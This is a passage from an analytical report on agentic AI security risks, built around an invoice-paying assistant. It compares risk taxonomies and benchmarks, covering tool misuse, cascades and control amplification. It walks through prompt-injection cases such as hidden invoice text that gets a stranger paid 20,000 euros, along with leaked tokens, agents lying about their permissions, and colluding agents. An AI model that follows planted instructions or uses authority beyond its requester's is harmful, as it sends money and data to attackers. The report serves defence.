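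The test is therefore whether the requester could have caused the effect alone and, if not, whether the company meant to allow it. A cash machine meets all four formal conditions, since the customer cannot open the vault, the machine can pay out from it, the customer asks, and the machine pays. Nobody calls this a confused deputy, because the bank decided that customers may withdraw their own money this way. Likewise, there is no amplification if a manager with a high enough limit approves the 20,000-euro payment. Ghosh and colleagues seem to make this distinction by including the word "unintended" in their name for the category.

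Other papers compare the agent's authority with something else. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) has a section on "authority amplification via tools", which is probably the closest published term. It compares an agent with a model that can only produce text, so any agent with a useful tool has amplified authority. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, applies "privilege amplification" to agents that start automated software pipelines. Goel compares what the agent can do inside its sandbox, which may be restricted, with what it can do through the pipeline, which can have production credentials and permission to release software. Either comparison can reveal a dangerous design, but neither shows whether an employee has exceeded a payment limit.

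#### Inherited credentials

An agent often gets its excess authority from the environment it runs in. Goel calls this ambient authority. It includes credentials, network access and other privileges that any tool in that environment can use, whether or not the task needs them. In one of Goel's scenarios, a company gives an assistant for developers broad access to its source code. A developer without access to a project can then ask the assistant to fetch that project's code. This requires no software vulnerability, because the assistant is working as designed.

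Credentials can also reach agents that were never meant to have them. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant with a powerful access token for GitHub. During a handoff, the token leaks to another agent that should have few privileges. An attacker sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private project public or delete it.

#### Delegation between agents

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case much like the invoice assistant. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read permission. One message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service carries out the order. The service cannot detect that the user authorized only a summary.

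*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a more general version, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent takes the request for a legitimate instruction. In systems that let agents create other agents, the first agent can instead create one with the missing permission and have it do the job. An agent may also lie or be mistaken about its authority. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes compromised agents that claim a false identity or inflated permissions to an orchestrator that does not check.

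*DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes a control system for delegated tasks, calls the root cause "delegation without attenuation", meaning that a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it too long. With attenuation, each agent can pass on at most the authority it received for the task. The limit at the end of a chain is then the smallest limit along it, so the invoice assistant could pay up to 500 euros for this employee, however many agents the request passed through.

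#### Permissions that are harmless apart

A combination of tools can have an effect that none of the individual permissions was meant to allow. Suppose one employee can pay existing suppliers and another can edit suppliers' bank details. Many companies separate these duties because someone with both permissions could send money to any account. An AI assistant works for both employees, so the administrator has given it both permissions. Either employee can now ask it to change a supplier's account number and then pay the supplier, which neither could have done alone.

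Goel describes such cases as composition risks, in which no single call is inherently unsafe and the danger comes from how the calls interact. They are easy to confuse with cascades. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, similarly distinguishes a chain, whose weaknesses an attacker reaches one after another, from a composite, whose weaknesses must all be present at the same time. The misread currency resembles a chain, since each error leads to the next. The two payment permissions resemble a composite because they are dangerous as soon as one agent holds both, even if every record is correct.

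Some combinations expose a weak rule without amplifying control. If the assistant splits the 20,000-euro invoice into 40 payments of 500 euros, each payment is within the employee's limit. Unless the company also limits the total, the employee could have made the same payments without the assistant, only more slowly. In that case there is no control amplification, and the company needs a better limit.

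### One event can be all three

Finally, suppose a stranger emails an invoice for 20,000 euros. Hidden text on it instructs the assistant to record the sender as a verified supplier and the invoice as approved. The employee has asked the assistant to deal with the day's invoices and never looks at this one. The reading step writes "verified supplier, approved, 20,000 euros due today". Because the invoice is marked "approved", the checking step skips the comparison with purchase orders. The payment step then sends the money through the service account.

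| Event | Is one call wrong on its own? | Does the harm vanish if an upstream output is corrected? | Could the employee have caused the effect alone? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays a 200-euro invoice twice | Yes | No | Yes | Tool misuse |
| The assistant reads 300 kroner as 300 euros | No | Yes | Yes | Cascading action chain |
| The assistant pays a genuine 20,000-euro invoice for an employee with a 500-euro limit | No | No | No | Control amplification |
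| A planted invoice leads to a 20,000-euro payment to a stranger | Yes | Yes | No | All three |

The "no" for the misread currency assumes that the payment step was supposed to rely on the record. In the planted case, a reviewer would stop the payment because the company has no order from this supplier. If someone corrected the record from the reading step, the later steps would not send the money, and the employee could not have paid 20,000 euros.

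One event can belong to all three categories, as the planted invoice does, because they describe different things. Tool misuse is an act, a cascade is the path by which harm spreads, and control amplification concerns how much authority is behind an effect. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* similarly describes a sequence in which an attacker changes an agent's goal, the agent misuses a tool, the failure cascades, and people trust a result they should have questioned.

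This affects how organizations count incidents. If a company records every category that applies, it counts the planted invoice three times, and the sum of its category totals will exceed the number of incidents. Politano's rule of one primary event per loss avoids the double counting, but a company following it would probably record this case only as an unauthorized payment, omitting the spread of the false record and the size of the service account's limit. A company could use Politano's rule to total its losses and still record the answers to all three tests for the engineers.

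### Causes and neighbouring events

Prompt injection is one possible cause of these three risks. It started the planted invoice case, but the double payment, the misread currency and the payment for the employee all happened without an attacker. It can also happen without producing any of them, for instance if the assistant follows hidden text and writes a rude summary. Khoo and colleagues record how a system failed separately from the hazard that resulted. They classify failures as faults in the agent, manipulation from outside, or malfunctions in a tool or resource.

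Memory poisoning plants false content in what an agent saves for later, and it can start a cascade that continues across sessions. A saved error need not involve poisoning, though. The assistant's false note about the Danish supplier's currency came from its own mistake. Memory poisoning and cascading failures are easy to confuse, and Sotiropoulos' slides explain how both happen in almost the same words, although the examples differ.

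In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with a component that the agent loads, such as a plugin or a tool description. A tampered payment tool could lead the assistant to misuse it, return false output that the assistant passes on, or open access to a stronger credential. The compromise is complete before any of this happens, so the company could discover it without ever seeing a bad payment.

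Misalignment means that an agent pursues a goal other than the one its users or developers intended. A misaligned agent that prioritizes finishing quickly might skip the payment log and pay twice, but an aligned agent that misunderstands a reminder might do the same. The second payment would be tool misuse in either case, and the log might not show why the agent made it.

Collusion is a separate event, in which agents cooperate against the interests of the people they serve. Ghosh and colleagues imagine two shopping assistants that recommend each other's vendors because of hidden incentives. This is not a cascade, because neither assistant accepts a false output by mistake. Collusion could involve control amplification if the agents pooled their permissions, for example if one changed a supplier's bank details so that the other could pay the new account.

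### Which control answers which category

Preventing tool misuse requires checks on each tool call. Ghosh and colleagues recommend narrow tool permissions and code that checks the type, range and units of each argument. These checks would reject a payment of minus 200 euros or one without a currency, but would accept both 200-euro payments. To prevent the double payment, the payment tool has to record which invoices it has paid and refuse to pay one twice. A company can also remove the assistant's access to the instant payment tool and only let it propose entries for Friday's payments. This follows OWASP's principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

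To contain a cascade, a system needs checks between steps. A payment limit would not have caught the misread currency, because 300 euros is an ordinary amount. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that steps exchange short, structured records that include their sources and the expected result. If the record linked to the original invoice, the payment step could check the currency against it before sending money. This check should preferably use separate code or a different model, since the same model might misread the small print again. Quotas and circuit breakers, which halt a run after too many actions or errors, can limit how far a mistake spreads. A delay before payment also leaves time to correct the record while that is still easy.

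Control amplification calls for limits tied to the requester. Goel recommends on-behalf-of tokens, which let an agent use a user's authority without exceeding it. The payment service would then apply this employee's 500-euro limit and refuse the 20,000-euro payment, even though the assistant had made no error. When an agent delegates work, the same limit has to apply to the agent that receives the task. *Delegation Without Trust* would require cryptographic proof at every handoff that a human originally granted the authority. *DelegateGuard* uses a monitor outside the model to check every proposed upload, email, memory entry or new delegate and decide whether to allow it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that if the company withdraws a permission during a long task, the change must interrupt agents already working, since a check at the start would miss it.

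Goel notes, however, that on-behalf-of tokens need their own infrastructure, complicate workflows when permissions are narrow, and give an agent less autonomy than its own identity would. An assistant that pays invoices overnight may have no logged-in user to act for, so someone has to decide in advance whose authority it uses and how much it can pay.

A small experiment by Goel gives some support for matching controls to failures. Goel built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and ran each of four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with a defence chosen for that scenario. A list of permitted tools reduced the runs in which the agent used an unnecessarily powerful tool from four to none. Removing secrets from the environment reduced unsafe runs from ten to none, as did checking pipeline scripts against a policy. Filtering out planted instructions reduced unsafe runs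 only from nine to five. Goel presents the test as an illustration, and the sample is small. A system that fails 20% of the time would still pass ten runs in a row about one time in ten. None of the scenarios involved an honest error spreading through later steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about cascades.

Human approval can help with all three categories if the right person gives it and sees the right information. The employee can decide on the double payment if the screen shows that the company has already paid the invoice. For the misread currency, the approver has to see the original document. Microsoft advises building approval requests from the underlying tool calls rather than from the agent's own description, but in this case the tool call would also contain the figure of 300 euros. For the 20,000-euro payment, the employee's approval adds nothing because the employee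 isn't authorized to pay that much, so the request has to go to someone who is.

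## Expert catalogues and where they disagree

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies. Five taxonomies that cover agentic systems come from NVIDIA, OWASP, Microsoft, a team of three researchers, and the cyber agencies of five governments. They include many of the same risks but divide them up differently. Tool misuse, cascading action chains and control amplification each have their own entry in some catalogues and are split up, merged or hard to find in others.

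### Who made the catalogues, and from what

OWASP consulted the most widely. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) describes its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as the result of more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organizations and technology vendors. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the December 2025 post launching the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say they designed the entries to respond to real incidents. They name a case for six of the ten, including one involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant, for tool misuse. For identity and privilege abuse and for cascading failures, they describe the pattern but name no case. They present all ten risks as the experience of early adopters, but the post supports this better for tool misuse than for the other two.

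Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, published its taxonomy in April 2025. According to Microsoft's announcement, the team catalogued failures from its internal tests, asked other groups in the company to vet the result, and interviewed outside practitioners. Microsoft announced a revised version in June 2026 and described the original as largely forward-looking. The revision draws on another twelve months of tests on deployed systems, which Microsoft says confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others.

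The NVIDIA catalogue is part of the framework by Ghosh and colleagues, who say they based the catalogue's categories on how ready companies are to deploy agents at scale but don't explain how they arrived at each rating. They could not check the ratings for tool misuse in their case study. The research assistant they tested had only read-only search tools, so they left tool misuse out of the test scenarios.

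The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, is for organizations that have to govern many different agents. National governments entered the field in May 2026, when the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the other Five Eyes intelligence alliance countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand partner, describes the document as practical guidance for designing, developing, deploying and operating agentic systems, and says it considers both threats to the systems and risks from the agents' own behaviour.

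These groups did not work independently. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document, and that the NVIDIA paper relies heavily on OWASP's guide to threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how a system could be attacked or fail. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, also sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list. The catalogues' agreement that a risk matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, and the groups may have overlooked the same risks.

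### What each catalogue sorts by

Ghosh and colleagues arrange risks in a grid. The columns show whether a risk sits in the tools and other components, the model, the memory and storage, or the system as a whole. The rows show whether its impact is low, medium or high. For example, a memory leak is a medium-impact risk in the memory column, and collusion between agents is a high-impact risk to the system. Ghosh and colleagues recommend ranking risks by factors including how autonomous the agent is, how widely companies use the relevant feature, how well current methods detect the problem, and how much damage one failure can do (the blast radius).

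A longer table near the end of the paper sorts more than two dozen hazards differently, by whether they concern the system, the flow between its parts or an agent's capabilities. It also gives separate ratings for how hard each hazard is to identify and how severe it is. The severity ratings often conflict with the grid:

| Risk | Impact in the grid | Difficulty of identifying it | Severity in the longer table |
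|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Low | Low | High |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) | Low | Low | High |
| Memory poisoning | Medium | High | High |
| Poisoned communication between agents | High | Medium | Medium |
| Collusion between agents | High | High | High |

One possible explanation is that the grid mixes severity with how hard a risk is to assess. Ghosh and colleagues describe several of its high-impact risks as hard to assess, so a severe risk that is easy to identify might end up in the low row. This fits tool misuse and jailbreaks, but not poisoned communication, which is in the high row although the longer table gives it only medium ratings. A team could leave tool misuse until last or make it a priority, depending on whether it read only the grid or only the longer table.

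How much damage tool misuse can do depends on the tool and its permissions, so no single rating could be right for every system. A company has to rate its own tools rather than copy a rating for the whole category.

OWASP's catalogue is a flat list of ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe tool misuse (ASI02) as agents that "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs". In identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), "leaked credentials let them operate far beyond their intended scope". In cascading failures (ASI08), "false signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact".

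Other summaries of the list interpret these phrases differently. TechRepublic gives ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse, and including excessive privilege makes ASI02 overlap with ASI03. Its version of ASI03 covers not only leaked credentials but also agents that unintentionally reuse or escalate access they inherited. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes a cascading failure as an error or false signal in one agent that spreads through interlinked agents, whereas the launch post mentions only automated pipelines. A pipeline can be a single agent working through several steps, so the choice of summary affects which incidents count as cascading failures.

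### Microsoft's two axes and seven additions

Microsoft divides failures into security failures, which damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, and safety failures, which affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. For example, an agent might give some users worse service than others without being instructed to, which is a safety failure. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, treat safety and security as one subject.

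Microsoft also separates novel failures from existing ones. Novel failures, such as those in messages between agents, are unique to agentic AI. Existing failures, such as bias and hallucination, also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more harmful in agents. In 2026, Microsoft described existing failures as "materially amplified" in agentic systems and gave memory poisoning as an example. This differs from control amplification because a known failure can become worse without anyone gaining authority.

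Whether a failure counts as novel or existing depends on what people have already observed, so the same failure can be reclassified over time. The distinction helps a security team decide where its experience with chatbots still applies. It is less useful for describing an incident, because a company that has lost money gains little from knowing whether the failure was new to the field.

Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision. The first is the tests on deployed systems. The second is the rapid spread of open-source agents, particularly OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026. An audit soon after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. Third, the Model Context Protocol had become the usual way to connect tools, and in 2025 researchers published 99 entries for related software in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Fourth,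 agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products.

The revision added seven failure modes:

- Agentic supply chain compromise occurs when a third-party component, such as a plugin or a prompt template, contains instructions in ordinary language that change what the agent does. The component need not contain any malicious code.
- Goal hijacking redirects the agent to a different final goal through instructions that look like part of its task, without fully compromising the agent.
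- Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it lacks, and the orchestrator does not check.
- A visual attack on a computer-use agent hides instructions in what the agent sees on the screen, for instance in text too small for a person to read.
- Session context contamination plants information early in a long session that biases later steps, although no single step triggers a safety control.
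- MCP and plugin abuse exploits the protocols that connect tools. For example, a malicious server may override the behaviour of a trusted one.
- Capability or architecture disclosure occurs when an agent reveals its tools, its standing instructions or the rules that decide when it asks for approval.

Some of these additions overlap. A poisoned tool description belongs under MCP and plugin abuse, but Microsoft recommends scanning tool descriptions for hidden instructions as a supply chain defence. The additions also occur at different stages of an attack. Capability disclosure may do little damage by itself, but Microsoft's testers found that it prepared the way for many of their most serious attacks.

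Six of the seven describe something an attacker does or causes, and the seventh, capability disclosure, matters mainly because an attacker can use what the agent reveals. This focus is to be expected in a revision based on red-teaming, because red teams simulate attacks. Microsoft still places most mistakes that involve no attacker under existing failures such as hallucination.

### Sorting by source of risk

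Khoo, Foo and Lee start from the agent rather than from attacks on it. They trace risks to the agent's components, the design of the system that joins them, and the agent's capabilities, such as running code or making business transactions. An organization works out which of these apply to its agent and then looks up the associated risks and controls. An agent that only reads documents therefore gets a shorter list than one that can also make payments. This should help a company with hundreds of agents, because the company does not have to consider every risk for each one. But the method can miss risks that arise from a combination of capabilities, such as the two payment permissions that are harmless apart, unless somebody also examines the capabilities together.

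The cyber agencies sort the risks into five broad groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists over-privileged agents, insecure third-party tools, misaligned goals, and emergent or deceptive behaviour among the problems the agencies warn about. Accountability is the most unusual group because unclear responsibility can prevent a company from finding out why money went to the wrong account, or who should have stopped it, without causing the error itself. Ghosh and colleagues list related hazards, such as gaps in monitoring and missing documentation, but none of OWASP's ten titles mentions accountability.

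In their conclusion, which ASIS International quotes, the agencies warn that privilege escalation, emergent behaviour, structural dependencies and gaps in accountability "can interact in unpredictable ways". They therefore expect some incidents to belong to several of their groups.

### Where the three categories end up

The table shows the closest match for each of the three categories. Only OWASP comes close to giving each category its own entry. The placements for the cyber agencies are the least certain because their groups are broad.

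| Catalogue | Tool misuse | Cascading action chain | Control amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Own entry, but split from choosing the wrong tool and from wrong parameters | No clear entry; parts appear under tool chaining and poisoned communication | Split between privilege compromise and excessive agency |
| OWASP agentic list | Own entry (ASI02), merged with harmful chains of permitted calls | Own entry (ASI08), which some summaries limit to several agents | Own entry (ASI03), merged with leaked credentials |
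| Microsoft | Split among causes, such as goal hijacking and MCP and plugin abuse | Partly covered by session context contamination and memory poisoning | Partly covered by inter-agent trust escalation |
| Khoo and colleagues | Split between tools, as components, and capabilities | Covered as inaccurate information that goes uncorrected | No single entry; mainly a matter of design |
| Five Eyes agencies | Probably split between design and configuration risks and behaviour risks | Probably within structural risks | Within privilege risks, merged with other excess permissions |

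The catalogues differ on the invoice assistant, which paid a genuine 20,000-euro invoice for an employee with a 500-euro limit. TechRepublic's wording of ASI03 covers the case because the assistant reused access it had inherited. Microsoft's inter-agent trust escalation does not, because no agent misrepresented its identity or permissions. Ghosh and colleagues' entry on excessive agency concerns chains of tools, but this payment took only a single call. The cyber agencies' privilege group would almost certainly include the case.

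The assistant that read 300 kroner as 300 euros is harder to place. No attacker was involved, so Microsoft's session context contamination does not apply. Only one agent did the work, which rules out ASI08 in Tenable's version. Ghosh and colleagues' closest category may be "incorrect decision-making", which includes flawed information. They rate its severity as low, which seems an underestimate for an error that did lasting damage. Khoo and colleagues' description fits well because it requires neither an attacker nor a second agent.

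These catalogues therefore give the least prominence to unintentional errors that spread through a single agent's own steps. Such errors are not necessarily rare, because security specialists wrote most of the lists and they pay more attention to attackers and multi-agent systems.

### OWASP's separate lists for models and agents

OWASP already had a Top 10 for applications that use language models. The 2025 edition in Sotiropoulos's slides includes misinformation, leakage of the system's standing instructions, weaknesses in how the system stores and retrieves text, and uncontrolled consumption of computing resources. Another entry, excessive agency, covers giving a model too much power to act. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say this was not enough for agents and they needed to go deeper. In their view, security changed once AI systems began to take actions.

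Excessive agency in the older list roughly corresponds to both tool misuse and privilege abuse in the agentic list. The split is useful because the two risks need different controls. The agentic list also adds risks that arise between agents, such as insecure communication and cascading failures. These entries would not apply to an application with a single model and no tools.

But the same product can have risks from both lists. The invoice assistant can invent an amount, which is a problem from the older list, and then pay it, which is a problem from the newer one, so its developers need both. OWASP intends the agentic list to be mapped to the older one rather than to replace it, and has also published a 2026 edition of the language-model list.

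*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), by the SingGuard Team at the AI Security Lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guardrail, a separate model that inspects text and tries to block dangerous requests and answers. The team built a taxonomy of 185 risk variants and compared it with three OWASP documents, and its coverage differs between them. It covers 8 of the 10 entries for language-model applications, but only 6 of the 10 for agentic applications and 8 of the 17 in a longer document on agentic threats and mitigations.

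The gaps exist because the team included only risks that the guardrail can detect in a single user request or a single response. This limit makes the guardrail fast and easy to add to different systems, but it excludes cascading failures and poisoned messages between agents, which develop over several steps. It also excludes architecture and governance issues, such as supply chain integrity and audit logs, and problems of model ability, such as misinformation from hallucination.

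A guardrail of this kind also can't reliably detect control amplification, even where its taxonomy mentions privilege escalation. The request to pay the 20,000-euro invoice looks the same whether or not the employee is authorized to approve it, and the guardrail does not have access to the company's permission records. The three coverage figures also come from the team that built the product, and they measure what its taxonomy includes, not how many attacks it stops.

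### Scoring the frameworks against a list of threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 security frameworks. The paper was a response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute, written for Crew Scaler, an organization then applying for charitable status. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the agentic Top 10, had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. It also ranked first for the design phase, and a toolkit from the CDAO ranked first for development and operation.

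To compare the frameworks, the team compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and used generative AI to propose threats from it, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed these for accuracy and removed or revised the weak ones. The final list had 193 items in nine categories, and the team scored each framework on each item using a three-point scale.

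One of their findings seems to contradict the score for OWASP. Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework reached majority coverage of even one category, yet OWASP covers 65.3% overall. The numbers fit together if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. The paper's other figures suggest this but do not prove it. OWASP's average would then be

0.653 × 3 = 1.96,

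which is just below the average of 2 that the team expected as a minimum. On such a scale, a framework that covered nothing would still score 1 on every item and so receive 33%. If no coverage counts as zero instead, OWASP's result becomes

(1.96 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 48%.

OWASP would still lead, but with just under half of the possible coverage rather than about two-thirds. The average score across all frameworks was 1.23 for non-determinism (when a system gives different results for the same input) and 1.34 for data leakage. The scale starts at 1, so both averages are close to no coverage.

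The scores also depend on judgment. One item concerns attackers who exploit keyboard shortcuts to make people approve actions by accident. If a framework advises companies to require human approval for dangerous actions and to make approval screens clear, one scorer might call that partial coverage and another none. Because the scale has only three points, such disagreements can move a framework's average considerably, so a difference of a few percentage points between two frameworks probably means little.

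The choice of items matters at least as much. Six consecutive items concern interfaces that hide what tools are doing, and a later item covers the same problem in inline suggestions. A framework with good advice on interfaces can therefore score repeatedly for much the same material. The team also told the AI model to explain how each threat differed from those that NIST and others had already documented for single models. This kept the list focused on multi-agent systems, but it disadvantages older frameworks because it excludes much of what they were written to cover.

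Nguyen and colleagues have no category for cascades. Their "agent-tool coupling" category includes a cascade in which one agent extracts the wrong user's details and passes them to a second agent, which assumes they are correct and retrieves the wrong account. It also includes a case of control amplification, in which an attacker gets one agent to carry out privileged operations for another. Because this category on tools contains examples of all three risks, a framework's score for it is a poor measure of how well the framework deals with any one of them.

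### Causes, events and impacts in one list

Politano divides incidents into causes, events and impacts, but most of these catalogues mix these categories. In OWASP's list, memory poisoning and supply chain vulnerabilities are mainly causes, tool misuse and unexpected code execution are events, and cascading failures are a way that harm spreads. "Rogue agents" refers to a kind of agent rather than something an agent did. Ghosh and colleagues' longer table includes physical and psychological harm to users, which is an impact, alongside jailbreaks, which can cause it.

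A single attack can therefore match several entries. For example, a poisoned memory (ASI06) can lead an agent to misuse a tool (ASI02), and the error can then spread to other agents (ASI08). Counting the reports under each entry would not show which risk was most common.

The usual reply is that the catalogues serve a different purpose. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Developers are meant to take each failure mode and ask whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. Overlap is mostly harmless here, because considering a poisoned tool description twice takes only a few extra minutes, while never considering it may leave the system vulnerable. Mixing causes and events can even help, because some engineers will recognize a weakness more easily from its source and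 others from its result.

This is a good defence of the lists as prompts for thinking, and it answers the complaint about double counting as long as nobody uses the number of entries as a measure. Microsoft, however, tells red teams to treat the seven additions as mandatory areas of coverage, and OWASP launched its Top 10 with an adoption challenge that offers organizations recognition and certification. Once a company can earn a certificate or compare itself with a competitor by the number of entries covered, the boundaries between entries matter.

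To serve both purposes, Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose recording a risk separately from the mechanisms that produce it and attaching tests to the mechanisms. Their worked example is the leakage of personal data. A model can reveal data a user has just entered or reproduce data it memorized in training. Using published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4, they show that disclosure of email addresses from the prompt rose from 0% to 51% after one example of the model disclosing such data, and to 84% after three. They give the worst severity rating to disclosure from the prompt at a rate of 60%, but to disclosure of memorized data at 30%, because users cannot know that the model memorized it.

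The same structure would suit the invoice assistant. A company could record "payment to the wrong account" once as the risk, list a planted instruction, a misread invoice and a poisoned memory as mechanisms, and test each one separately. Incident counts would still be correct, and engineers would still know what to fix. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues have published the full method for only one risk, which concerns a model's answers rather than an agent's actions. They keep most of their other tests and thresholds private as part of their auditing business, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the approach works as well for a failure that spreads over many steps.

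## Controlled tests of single agents with tools

Researchers run tests to find out whether agents misuse tools, since a catalogue can list this risk without showing that it occurs. They give an agent a task and a set of tools in an environment they control, run it many times and count the runs in which it does something it shouldn't. In some tests, an attacker has planted instructions for the agent to find. In others there is no attacker, and researchers observe what the agent does with powerful tools when a request is vague or a task is hard to finish within the rules.

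### How the two kinds of test work

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a stranger could get the invoice assistant to send money. The tester builds a copy of the mailbox and a payment tool that moves no real money, then asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices. One invoice contains a hidden instruction to send an extra 200 euros to another account. A short program can check whether that account received anything. As a baseline, the tester makes the same request without the hidden instruction to see whether the assistant can pay the invoices at all.

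Kim and colleagues would call this attacker an external adversary, someone who cannot talk to the agent but can change material that it reads. They consider this kind of attacker the most constrained, but highly realistic. User-level adversaries control part of the agent's input, and internal adversaries can tamper with its memory or model. An assistant that ignores hidden lines in invoices might still obey a dishonest employee, so a good score against one kind of attacker may not predict a good score against another.

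A test without an attacker might give the agent the request "clear out the old supplier records" and two tools, one that archives records and one that deletes them. This test is harder to score because someone has to decide whether deleting the records went beyond what the user meant. It also has no hidden line to remove, so the tester needs another comparison, such as a different model or a clearer version of the same request.

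Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1 used both designs on one agent. Without defences, the agent needlessly used the shell (a program that runs typed operating-system commands) in 40% of runs and followed planted instructions in 90%. Goel counts both as unsafe behaviour, defined as any action beyond the task's intended scope. But opening a file through the shell may do no damage, whereas obeying a planted instruction lets an attacker choose what the agent does next. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't show how much more harm attacks cause than accidents.

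The results also depend on the permissions Goel chose, since an agent without a shell cannot misuse one. A company that gives the same model different tools can't assume that its own rate will be similar to the percentage from a test like this.

### Two early benchmarks

ToolEmu (2023), by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, tested agents without an attacker. Building a realistic bank or mail system for every test takes a lot of work, so they had a language model imitate the tools. When the agent called a tool, this model wrote a plausible result, and the agent continued as if the call had gone through. This let them cover 144 cases with 36 sets of tools. Many requests left out information the agent needed to act safely. Another model scored each run separately for safety and helpfulness.

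Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the cases, though Ruan and colleagues had picked cases in which a mistake would be serious. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen, so almost a third may have come from the simulation or the scoring.

AgentDojo (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, tested agents against planted instructions. It used working programs with invented data for an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each combining a task with an attacker's goal. After each run, code checked the state of the environment to see whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had done what the attacker wanted. In the original results, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded less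 than 25% of the time.

AgentDojo reported both task completion and attack success because either number can mislead on its own. An agent that refuses to open emails is immune to instructions in them, but it can't handle invoices that arrive by email. An agent too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions will also look secure until its developer switches to a more capable model.

### Planted instructions in 2026

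The percentages from 2023 and 2024 describe models that companies have since replaced. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. It now generates attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23%, which is presumably the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

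| Test | Is there an attacker? | Unsafe runs or successful attacks | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu (2023), safest agent | No | 23.9% | Scored separately, as helpfulness |
| AgentDojo (2024), best agents | Yes | Under 25% | Under 66% without an attack |
| Goel (GPT-5.1), needless use of the shell | No | 40% | Not part of the score |
| Goel (GPT-5.1), planted instructions | Yes | 90% | Not part of the score |
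| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), indirect prompt injection | Yes | 0.21% | Not given with the score |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because each test used its own tasks and attacks. The last column also shows that the more recent results omit task completion, which is half of what AgentDojo measured. OpenAI says its training preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but it doesn't report a completion rate alongside the 99.79% security score. GPT-6 Astra is a very capable model, so it's unlikely that it resists attacks by being too weak to carry them out. It could still be more cautious with outside text than a user would like, and the security score would not show that.

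The 99.79% is an average over single attempts, but anyone can email an accounts department as often as they like. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.21% success rate per attempt would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, down from about 98% at the earlier rate of 3.77%. Real attempts are not independent. The actual chance could be lower, because a wording that fails once may fail every time, or higher, because an attacker may learn from each failure.

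OpenAI already uses a stricter score for jailbreaks. In its tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, a model given n attempts to resist passes only if it withstands all n. Scoring prompt injection the same way would be more useful to a company whose agent reads mail from strangers.

Test results also depend on the choice of attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated red-teaming agent and then measured its resistance with tests from the same GPT-Red programme. In one of its jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data, which helps to show whether the resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI does not mention a similar split for its internal test of indirect injection, so that test's result is good evidence that known kinds of planted text now succeed much less often against this model, but weaker evidence about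 new kinds.

### Agents that break rules without an attacker

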